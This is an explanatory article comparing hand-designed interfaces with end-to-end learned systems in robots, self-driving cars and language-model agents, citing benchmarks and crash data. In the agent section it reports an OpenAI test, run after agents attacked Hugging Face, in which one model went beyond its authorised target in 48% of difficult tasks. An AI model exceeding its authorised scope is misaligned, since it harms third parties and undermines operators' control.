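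In another benchmark, GemBench, end-to-end training had an advantage on tasks like those in training. An end-to-end policy succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a version with a language-model planner. On long tasks, the planner version did better, succeeding 17.4% of the time compared with 0.3% for the end-to-end policy. The planner version also had a modified motion policy, so its gain on long tasks did not come from planning alone.

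Some of the most dramatic comparisons were unfair to the VLAs. LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, changes the goal of each task, and VLAs originally scored between 0% and 1% on it. But its released code took each instruction from a file name that had not changed, so the robots were still given the old instructions. A robot might have put the bowl on the plate, as instructed, and failed because the new goal was to put it on the stove. When other researchers supplied the right instructions, π0.5 scored between 11% and 61%. The best system that wrote programs still led, scoring 96% on three of the four groups of tasks.

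Designed systems also did much better at respecting a stated constraint. On a benchmark that tests whether a robot leaves obstacles undisturbed, SafeHarness, a designed system, succeeded in 91.9% of episodes, against 17.1% for π0.5. Coding agents with the same skills but without SafeHarness's safety structure disturbed obstacles in 56–66% of episodes, so the result came from that structure, not the language model. A delivery robot's rule about people is the same kind of constraint.

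### What the interface leaves out

Modular robots have struggled with tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, partly because their interfaces often describe positions but not forces. The review by Li and colleagues describes a test of this on a real robot arm. Programs that could read the force on the gripper opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each. With the same language model, skills and instructions but no force readings, the programs opened the drawer four times and turned the handle once.

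A weak program can also make an interface look worse than it is. In a simulated nut-fitting task, one system succeeded 9% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its programs. With the same functions and starting positions, it succeeded 98% of the time with Opus 5 and 100% with Opus 5.5. Older comparisons in which such failures were attributed to the interface may be out of date.

Robots can also fail when they chain together skills that work well separately. In one study of household tasks, a picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time alone, but robots that chained skills together completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. Each skill had been trained from tidy starting states, but the previous skill often left an untidy one. The command "pick up the cup" doesn't specify where the hand should end up or how the cup should be standing. Another system, which checked that the scene was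 ready before each call to a learned skill, raised success on long tasks from 23.1% to 63.5%.

A modular design also does not guarantee that a robot will work outside its simulator. A coding agent wrote a program for inserting a charger entirely in simulation, and it failed in every real trial because the robot could not grasp the plug. When the agent developed the program on the real arm and used the simulator only to check ideas, the program succeeded every time. A list of positions does not hide the differences between real and simulated plugs the way a map does for rooms.

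Slowness is the most persistent disadvantage of robots with designed interfaces. *Mind2Act World* (2026) tested a language-model agent and several end-to-end policies on physical tasks in a simulator that paused while they chose each action. The agent succeeded 39.0% of the time and the best end-to-end policy 19.6%. But each agent call took 11 to 36 seconds, while the policies took less than half a second. A delivery robot moving at 1.4 metres per second would travel at least 15 metres during one agent call.

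Writing the program in advance avoids most of this delay. In one simulated task, the coding agent whose programs did so well on LIBERO spent 17 minutes producing actions in its first successful attempt, while the finished program took about 6 seconds. This is another form of amortisation, but it produces code that engineers can read and edit, unlike a distilled policy. Developing the program can take a long time, however. On one pair of real robot arms, agents took between 1.5 and 45 hours to first succeed, depending on the task, and after 240 hours they still had no program that could plug in an Ethernet cable without an agent's help.

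### Using both in one robot

Many of the strongest recent systems use a designed interface for some decisions and a learned policy for others. Li and colleagues report a test on 60 matched episodes in which a VLA alone succeeded in 32, a language model that wrote code succeeded in 40, and code that handed the grasping to the VLA succeeded in 51. The code can easily specify the order of steps, which is hard to learn from a few demonstrations, and the VLA can make the small corrections that grasping requires, which are hard to write down.

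A combined robot can also use a run-time objective. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot that predicts the chance of success for several plans and gives the most promising one to a learned policy. When it had to put a towel in a cabinet, it chose to fold the towel first because it predicted a higher chance of success. It succeeded 55% of the time both with towels it had seen in training and with new ones, while a baseline succeeded 45% of the time with familiar towels and 30% with new ones. Because the prediction is learned, it is as hard to interpret as other learned scores.

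Robots that people call end-to-end may still have designed objectives in their low-level controllers. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a contest in which every team trained policies for the same model of humanoid robot, using only the organisers' data. The winners fine-tuned π0.5 on about 1,000 demonstrations, then on about 100 more from the final venue, and scored 71 out of 100. Their network chose target positions for the joints, and a conventional controller drove the motors by minimising a weighted sum of designed penalty terms for things such as balance and arm movement, subject to limits on torque and friction. No modular team took part, so the contest does not show which approach is better, but its VLAs depended on an objective optimised at run time to keep the robot upright.

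### Where to put the interface

The delivery company has few demonstrations from any one street, and its robot will train largely in simulation. Both are reasons to put a map of people and obstacles between the cameras and the planner. A company with millions of recorded hours from its own pavements would depend less on the map for good performance, because its robot would train in conditions similar to those it works in, but it might still want the map for the penalty.

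The robot is also rarely near its physical limits. Following a planned path made the reliable drones 8% to 14% slower because they had to hold back power for corrections, but a robot moving at walking pace has plenty of power to spare. Ice would be an exception. A robot that starts to slide towards a pedestrian has too little grip to follow its planned path, and a reflex trained the way Ilie and colleagues trained their car would probably do better. The company could use the planner normally and switch to the reflex only when the wheels lose their grip.

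## Self-driving cars

Customers in Austin, Texas, can ride in self-driving taxis of both designs, since Waymo and Tesla each began carrying passengers there in 2025. Waymo's system lists the objects around the car in a form that engineers can read, and a separate component checks each path before the car follows it. Tesla uses one network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Both companies replaced an older design that had far more hand-written parts, and their reasons for the change are better documented than its effect on safety.

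### The written cost and its problems

For about two decades, most self-driving cars used a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A typical planner generated candidate paths and chose the one that scored best under a formula engineers had written, so it had a run-time objective, like the planning robot.

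Suppose a van has double-parked in front of the car. The planner adds 1 point for each second of delay and w points for each second in the oncoming lane, then picks the option with the lower total. Waiting for the van to leave would take 60 seconds and add 60 points. Going round it would take 4 seconds in the oncoming lane and add 4w points, so the car goes round if w is below 15.

On a straight, empty road, most drivers would pass the van at once, so w should be well below 15. Just before the top of a hill they would wait, so w should be much higher. Engineers could make w depend on how far the car can see, but they would still need a term for the van's driver walking back with the keys, and another for a cyclist about to overtake the van. They would also have to balance each new term against the old ones. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem, in which the range of driving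 situations is effectively unlimited and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave a similar reason for changing the company's design. He said that an explicit, modular system was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This differs from Millidge's argument that separate goals take too much computation. If people cannot write down the right trade-offs, a faster computer will not fix a hand-written cost function. A learned cost function might help, and Zeng and colleagues had already trained one for cars in 2021.

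### One network at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network that turns camera images into commands for the car's controls.

They describe a common way to train such networks in two phases. The network first learns to predict what human drivers did, so it picks up their habits, such as when to wait behind a van. It does less well in rare situations, where it has few examples to learn from and people react inconsistently. Engineers then use reinforcement learning on those situations, often in simulation, with rewards for goals such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions.

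The second phase brings back some of the values that were hard to codify, this time as a training objective. The reward may not need to be as complete as the old cost function, because it corrects a network that already drives roughly like a person. But as with the reward-trained robot, engineers have to retrain the car to change how it weighs delay against risk.

The British company Wayve, founded in 2017, also trains one network for the whole driving task, and it argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. But its diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find out how this part works, but Wayve has written about an "Emergency Reflex" that can use extra sensors. Wayve and Tesla both promote the simplicity of their designs to investors, so they have a reason to play down any modules they use.

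### Parallel systems at Mobileye and Nvidia

Other suppliers run a learned system alongside a more traditional one. Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Nvidia have developed a driver-assistance system in which an end-to-end network does most of the driving while a conventional software stack runs in parallel as a safeguard. Nvidia also sells tools to other carmakers. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, its releases in early 2026 included a world model, a large evaluation dataset and an open-source driving agent.

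Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies many carmakers, has long used separate modules, including one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and lidar. In 2017 it published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula covers the case where the car in front suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, c, while the car behind accelerates at a for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at a gentler rate, b. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds and a at 2, b at 4 and c at 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 26 metres. If engineers set b to 5 instead, the gap falls to about 19 metres.

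A regulator can read this rule and argue about each of the four numbers that engineers choose (ρ, a, b and c), which nobody can do with a trained policy. The formula also shows a drawback of caution, because other drivers will keep cutting in front of a car that leaves 26 metres in heavy traffic. However, the rule only defines a safe gap. Another part of the system has to decide when to overtake or how firmly to merge.

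### What Waymo gave up and what it kept

Waymo's early cars used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians, one to track cars and one to recognise when a traffic light changed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain as the service grew. The company replaced it with a few large networks.

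Waymo's December 2025 post describes three parts of its driving system. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough to respond to sudden hazards. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Training signals pass back through all three, so Waymo trains its modules end to end.

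Waymo also stopped having programmers decide how to describe each object. In an early system, the record for a car might have contained its type, speed and turn signal. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The encoder now learns its own numerical description of each object, which might capture the position of a pedestrian's head and legs.

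The encoder still produces a readable list of objects and road features alongside these learned descriptions. Engineers can compare the list with what was really on the road, and Waymo uses it to check paths, run simulations efficiently and judge driving. The world decoder receives the learned descriptions as well as the list, which avoids the loss of information that a narrow interface can cause. But the list may not explain the car's choice, because the decoder could react to something missing from it or give too little weight to a pedestrian on it.

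Waymo had tried a design closer to Tesla's in a research model, EMMA, which went directly from camera images to paths. EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed too much computation for a commercial car. Dolgov calls such single networks easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, was less categorical, saying the field had not agreed on whether a single component is ideal.

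#### The Critic

Waymo trains a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate driving on collisions, traffic law and softer qualities such as how comfortable the braking feels. In simulation, the driving model learns from rewards and penalties for its actions. The Critic also searches records of real journeys for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them and uses the Critic to check in simulation that the problem is gone.

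Waymo's Critic is an explicit training objective, but it is learned rather than written by hand. An engineer can get its score for a particular manoeuvre but cannot read a formula for comfort. Waymo says that without a strong Critic the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". However, the Critic could share the driving model's mistakes, because Waymo builds both of them and the simulator from the same foundation model. If the foundation model does not understand a kind of road layout, all three might get it wrong.

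#### The onboard check

In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The delivery robot has a similar checker.

The limits in Waymo's layer may be written by hand, but the layer is "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning. The delivery robot's rule needs only the distance to a person and the robot's speed. A rule against risking a collision also needs a forecast of what the person will do, which is hard to write by hand, so Waymo's layer is probably less readable than Mobileye's formula.

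Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does afterwards. That information would show how much the layer contributes. If it rejects a path once in a million miles, nearly all of the car's good driving comes from the trained model, though the layer could still prevent some of the worst crashes.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at Waymo's scale. The company has not published the tests behind this claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that stricter standards would also favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

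### Planning benchmarks

Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because they test every planner in the same situations. nuPlan, released by the self-driving company Motional, recreates scenes from human drives and lets a planner control the car for 15 seconds. It scores the planner on collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to basic traffic rules.

The winner of the 2023 nuPlan contest relied on a planner, PDM-Closed, that simulated 15 ways of following the lane, combining five speeds with three sideways positions, and chose the one that a hand-written scoring rule rated highest. PDM-Closed scored about 93 out of 100 on a standard set of scenes. A learned planner from the same team was much better at predicting what the human driver had done, but scored about 50 when it had to drive.

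This was a success for a written run-time objective, though the test suited it because PDM-Closed chose its path using nearly the same measures that nuPlan used to grade it. PDM-Closed also could not change lanes on its own. The 2024 PLUTO paper reported that its learned planner scored higher than PDM-Closed, although the best version of PLUTO still used a rule-based step to score its candidate paths.

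NAVSIM, a later benchmark, starts from camera and lidar data instead of a ready-made list of objects. It grades a four-second path with a written formula:

score = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable path with 0.8 for progress scores 11/12, or 0.92, overall, and a path that hits another car scores 0. A safe but slow path with 0.4 for progress scores 0.75, so the formula penalizes excessive caution.

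A planner cannot use this formula while driving, because the formula needs the true positions and future movements of other road users. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM contest, learned to predict the formula's separate terms from sensor data and used these predictions to choose among thousands of fixed paths. By 2025, the best learned planners came within a few points of the human drivers' score. In NAVSIM, then, the written objective is used to score planners and help train them, and the planners choose paths using a learned approximation of it.

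Other road users in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, as they do in Abouelazm and colleagues' tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a planner can merge or negotiate a narrow street. Waymo prefers simulations in which the other traffic reacts.

### Crash records

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record. Its safety data hub (Waymo, through June 2026) covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver and compares the results with how average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas.

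| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on few events. It implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. The injury figure is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, so chance affects it much less.

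The human figures come from police reports, which leave out many crashes, so Waymo raised the benchmark for injuries by assuming that 32% go unreported. Most of the gap remains without this adjustment, with the human rate at about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's about 74% lower. The benchmark also leaves out freeways and is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Waymo did the comparison itself, but it uses federal crash reports and publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the work. In a comment that Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update, Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, said that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, and that analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

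Waymo's design has not prevented every mistake. In 2025, Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars because their software let them run into chains, gates and similar barriers (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). A check on the planned path cannot prevent a collision with a chain that the perception system fails to detect.

#### Tesla's early crashes

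Federal data list nine crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis between July and November 2025, over roughly 500,000 miles. Jacobs calculates in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that this is one crash every 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes. Each robotaxi had a safety monitor who could intervene.

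Comparing Tesla with human drivers is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report even trivial contact, such as scraping a kerb, that a human driver would never report to the police. Waymo files the same kind of report, so it is a fairer comparison. An earlier article, Jacobs' *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, counts 1,267 Waymo reports over about 125 million miles, or one every 98,600. At that rate, 500,000 miles would produce about five reports. Nine or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the data suggest that Tesla did worse but do not establish it. Tesla also had safety monitors to prevent crashes, and Waymo did not.

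Some of the crashes were not caused by the software. Tesla at first had its crash descriptions withheld as confidential. After their release, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that at least two crashes happened while a remote human operator was driving. In one, the operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence.

#### Tesla without monitors

Tesla began running cars without safety monitors in Austin in January 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the company reports that these cars had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October, with no injuries or airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance.

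Zero injuries in 3.1 million miles is good evidence that the cars did better than that estimate, if the miles are comparable. It is not enough to show whether Tesla's injury rate differs from Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would have had about two on average, and would have had none about one time in eight. Tesla's true rate could still be as high as about 1 per million miles at the 95% confidence level.

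Tesla's total excludes miles with monitors aboard and test cars with human drivers. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly by AI, counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in the federal file by autumn, up from 22 in July. The cars were typically moving at 1 mile per hour before the crash. The article also lists four September crashes outside the robotaxi service, in which test drivers were at the wheel of Tesla's new Cybercab. Two of these caused minor injuries.

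In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petition's evidence is three links to video footage. A speed limit is an easy rule to write down, so a checker could reject any path above the posted limit, though the car would still have to recognise that the school zone was active.

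### How much each company drives

In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart in which Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles without monitors in Austin in one week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explains that the chart compared Tesla's best week, ending 18 October, with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in that quarter, about seven times the 558,000 that Tesla's cars drove in their best week.

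Tesla has grown quickly since. On 11 November, Texas had 1,302 registered Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), which warns that a registered car may not be in service. In early December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this might include supervised driving. At October's best weekly rate, the driverless total would have reached only about 6.7 million miles by then, so either driverless mileage grew rapidly or Tesla's figure includes other miles.

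At the end of 2026, Waymo had the most driverless miles, and its design still had readable parts. But Tesla had registered a fleet of similar size in Texas less than two years after its first robotaxi rides, so Waymo's lead does not guarantee that its design will survive the competition.

### Other differences between the two services

Waymo and Tesla differ in so many respects that their records cannot isolate the effect of a readable design.

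| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as an additional input | Tesla says it does not need them |
| Start of the project or service | 2009, as a Google project | First robotaxi rides in June 2025 |
| Driverless record | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | 3.1 million miles by 18 October 2026 |
| Where the driverless miles come from | Five areas in California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia | Cities in Texas and Florida |
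| Published crash data | Report numbers that others can check | Descriptions withheld at first |

Sensors alone could account for a large difference between Waymo and Tesla. Thirumalai says that Waymo's models saw far better with all three types of sensor than with any of them removed. In Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Elluswamy says that Tesla's results prove cameras are enough. That claim rested on 380,000 miles, a distance over which about 0.25 injury crashes would be expected at Waymo's rate.

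Roads and conditions differ too. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a company can look safer by working in an easier city. Only about 4% of Tesla's driverless miles were in rain. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that even a long series of flawless rides is little evidence of safety, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. It also argues that a car's record with a safety driver may not predict its record without one.

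A better test of a readable design would run the same car with and without its readable parts. Hartmann and Naghizadeh came closer to this. They added written limits for roads and other cars to a finished driving policy, which reduced its collisions and road departures in simulation. Waymo could replay its recorded journeys with the validation layer switched off and publish how the results differ.

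The success of each design also need not depend on the hardware it now uses. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the equipment on a Waymo costs about ten times as much as on a comparable Tesla, which makes it harder for Waymo to expand. Most of that difference comes from sensors, and a company could remove lidar and keep its onboard check. According to a reader's comment under Understanding AI's article, Comma.ai, which sells a camera-based driving system that owners add to ordinary cars, already combines end-to-end training with a separate safety processor that checks the commands sent to the car.

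## Fixed workflows against trained language-model agents

Language models now answer customers' questions, fix software and do research on the web. Designers of these systems face much the same choice as the makers of self-driving cars. They can fix the steps of a task in advance and use the model to carry out each one, or train the model to choose the steps itself.

Suppose the delivery company wants to settle claims for damaged parcels. In a workflow, an engineer writes a program for the whole procedure. The program uses a language model to find the order number in the customer's email, looks up the order, uses the model to check whether the attached photo shows damage, and calculates a refund of up to $50. The model then drafts a reply. A separate call to a language model acts as a critic and scores the draft from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements, such as stating the amount and the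 payment date. If the score is below 7, the program requests another draft, and after three failures it passes the claim to a person.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code directs the model, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. An agent for the claims would get the database, the refund system and the email account as tools, and an instruction such as "Settle this claim fairly and refund at most $50." It would pick a tool, read the result, choose the next action and stop when it judged the claim settled. Developers train models for this work with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, with a reward that depends on the final outcome. The agent could handle situations that the workflow's engineer never thought of, such as a customer sending the wrong photo.

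### What people can still read

The company can edit the workflow's refund limit, the order of its steps and the critic's requirements. The critic's score is an objective used at run time, but it is learned, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model.

People can still read the trained agent's instruction and change $50 to $80 in seconds. But the instruction does not score outcomes, so it is not an explicit objective. The agent's weights determine what counts as fair and whether $50 is a firm limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that OpenAI ran after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The test measured whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one test by the developer, but it suggests that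 how firmly a model keeps to a limit depends on its training.

Many agents also keep a task list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues built a typical version in *Beyond the Model* (2026). The model writes up to ten items and marks at most one as in progress. The software keeps showing the list to the model and reminds it to update the list when it is out of date. A person could read the list halfway through a task to see what the agent plans to do next, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

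### Software repair

Software repair is the easiest place to compare the two designs because tests can check the repairs automatically. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow in which the model does not choose the next step. The program shows the language model GPT-4o a bug report and a list of the project's files, and asks which files look suspicious. It then narrows the search to classes and functions, and finally to small sections of code. It runs that last step four times and requests ten repairs for each resulting set of locations, which gives 40 candidate patches.

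The program also has the model write tests that should reproduce the bug. It keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing tests and the new ones, then submits the most common of these.

This workflow fixed 32% of 300 bugs at $0.70 per bug attempted. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, fixed 18% to 23%, depending on the model, at $1.62 to $2.53 per attempt. The workflow cost about $2.20 per successful repair, and SWE-agent cost at least $7. Some commercial systems fixed more, up to 43%, but most did not publish enough detail for anyone to check their methods.

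Much of the workflow's success came from how it chose among candidate patches. Majority voting alone fixed 77 bugs, adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96. A perfect choice among the same patches would have fixed 126. The new tests were unreliable, since the official repair passed only 94 of the 213 that reproduced the reported bug. They still helped, partly because the program ignored a new test if no patch could pass it.

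Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' results on the models, which misused tools, got lost over 30 or 40 turns and had trouble ignoring misleading feedback. If that was the cause, better models should shrink the workflow's lead.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a model with 72 billion weights to write both the patches and the tests in a workflow of this kind. The program gives each patch a score:

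score = share of failing tests that the patch fixes + share of passing tests that still pass

A patch that fixes 8 of 10 failing tests and preserves 19 of 20 passing ones scores 0.8 + 0.95 = 1.75. The workflow solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified with 40 patches and 40 tests per problem, and 48.0% with one of each. Yang and colleagues then trained the model on 5,000 recorded agent runs and let it choose its own steps, and it solved 48.6% in a single attempt. The workflow and the agent therefore performed about equally with one attempt each, and the workflow's lead came from choosing among many attempts, which an agent could also do.

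*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 50.8% of tasks in an Agentless-style workflow with 40 patches and 49.0% in a version of SWE-agent with added tools.

A workflow can still be useful for training. Each step produces a single answer that software can check, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it gets any reward, and its training often becomes unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend training on workflows as preparation for training agents. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise applies reinforcement learning only to the step that writes the repair.

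Fixed workflows are poorly suited to tasks that require revising earlier steps. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticises earlier repair systems that could not revise their diagnosis once all their patches had failed. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder got more research code to run correctly as an agent than in a prompt-based workflow, probably because the agent could read the errors, edit the script and run it again.

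### Whether better models need less structure

Agents also differ in how much software, called a harness or scaffold, surrounds the model. The harness mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code that give the model a command line, while OpenHands is far more elaborate. Both let the model choose its steps. The first two rows below come from Hu and colleagues and the last from *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

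| Model, on SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% | 29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 3% |

The gain also shrank as a share of the remaining failures, so the decline was not only due to scores approaching 100%. Some of the decline may reflect familiarity, since developers train their models on this kind of task and leading models had already seen some of the problems. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with a more elaborate harness on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest DeepSeek model they tested, the more elaborate harness solved only two more of 300 problems.

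But structure still helped in other tests with strong models. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.4, its scaffold solved 67.4% of problems, 8.3 percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent and 6.3 more than Anthropic's Claude Code. When Hu and colleagues asked models to write whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness, and weaker models could not use it well.

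*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a similar result on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks. The most capable model gained the most from its scaffold on the harder tasks, although the researcher, Starace, had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold.

### Office tasks and their costs

Most businesses that use language models still run them in fixed workflows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 case studies used structured workflows, mainly for control and human oversight. In the paper's survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Models have improved since, so these figures may be out of date.

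Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared the designs on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and airline rules. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout and gave the workflow and the agent the same tools.

| Design | Average correctness | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| Agent that chose its own steps | 0.56 | $1.66 |
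| Single call without tools | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the researchers had tuned the workflows by hand over about six weeks, while the agent had a default prompt. Hand-tuned prompts raised even the single call to 0.56, so some of the workflow's lead came from what people had learned about the tasks.

On a retail customer service benchmark, the task closest to the parcel claims, the agent was correct 56% of the time at 7.0 cents a task, and the workflow was correct 52% of the time at 4.8 cents. If every failure takes $5 of an employee's time, a claim costs about $2.27 with the agent and $2.45 with the workflow. If the four-point difference is real, the agent is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than about 57 cents.

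A separate reviewer may help models follow rules somewhat better. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. A fixed pipeline got 90.5% of cases right, a model that chose its own tools got 88.8%, and a setup with a reviewer got 92.1%. The choice of setup made a statistically significant difference for only two of the four models.

A fixed plan can also hold back a strong model. *OOPMAS* (2026) compared a single workflow, found by automated search, with a system that writes a new workflow for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and the system that wrote new ones scored 51.0%, because the model often wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, the second system scored 92.4%, about 27 points more than the fixed workflow, which therefore stayed near 65%. The researchers were testing their own system against a rival, but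 the results fit the idea that weak models need a fixed plan, while strong ones can write better plans themselves.

For repetitive work, though, cost can favor fixed workflows. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes letting an agent solve a new kind of IT fault once and then turning its successful steps into a fixed program, much as coding agents did for robot arms. If most parcel claims follow the same few patterns, the company could handle those with programs and leave the unusual ones to an agent.

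### Web research and computer use

A simple research workflow retrieves documents related to a question and gives them to a model. An agent can search again after reading the first results. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a shift from agents that follow elaborate prompts to models trained with reinforcement learning to decide when and how to search.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) was an early example. Training on whole tasks raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. It averaged 23 steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. In *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025), reinforcement learning added 12.3 points to the score of a model with 32 billion weights that had already learned from examples. The model reached 33.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, and beat DeepSeek-V3.1, which is over 20 times larger.

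*Vision-DeepResearch* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of structure from the effect of training, using questions that involve images. Simple retrieval workflows added little to a model's score, while letting the model search step by step added much more. Training a model with 8 billion weights added another 10.4 points in the same agent loop. These studies show that training improves research agents, but they did not train a fixed workflow as thoroughly.

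Researchers also use fixed workflows to train agents. In *O-Researcher*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents divide up research tasks, debate them and check the results, then trained a single model on the output. In *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, Gao et al. (2026) instead added structure after training. Their agent's scores rose further when they gave it a tool for summarising text and combined the answers from 16 attempts.

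There is less evidence for computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model, but that claim is about the whole product and does not show how much of its performance comes from the model's training and how much from the software around it.

### What the scaffold contributes

A scaffold can set the plan in advance, score results, supply tools, run several attempts or manage the model's memory. If a comparison changes several of these at once, we cannot tell which one mattered, so Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, on the tasks that involved writing whole programs.

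| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 points | +3.54 points |
| Specialised helpers for analysis, testing and review | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Task list | Small gain | Small gain |
| Compressed history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

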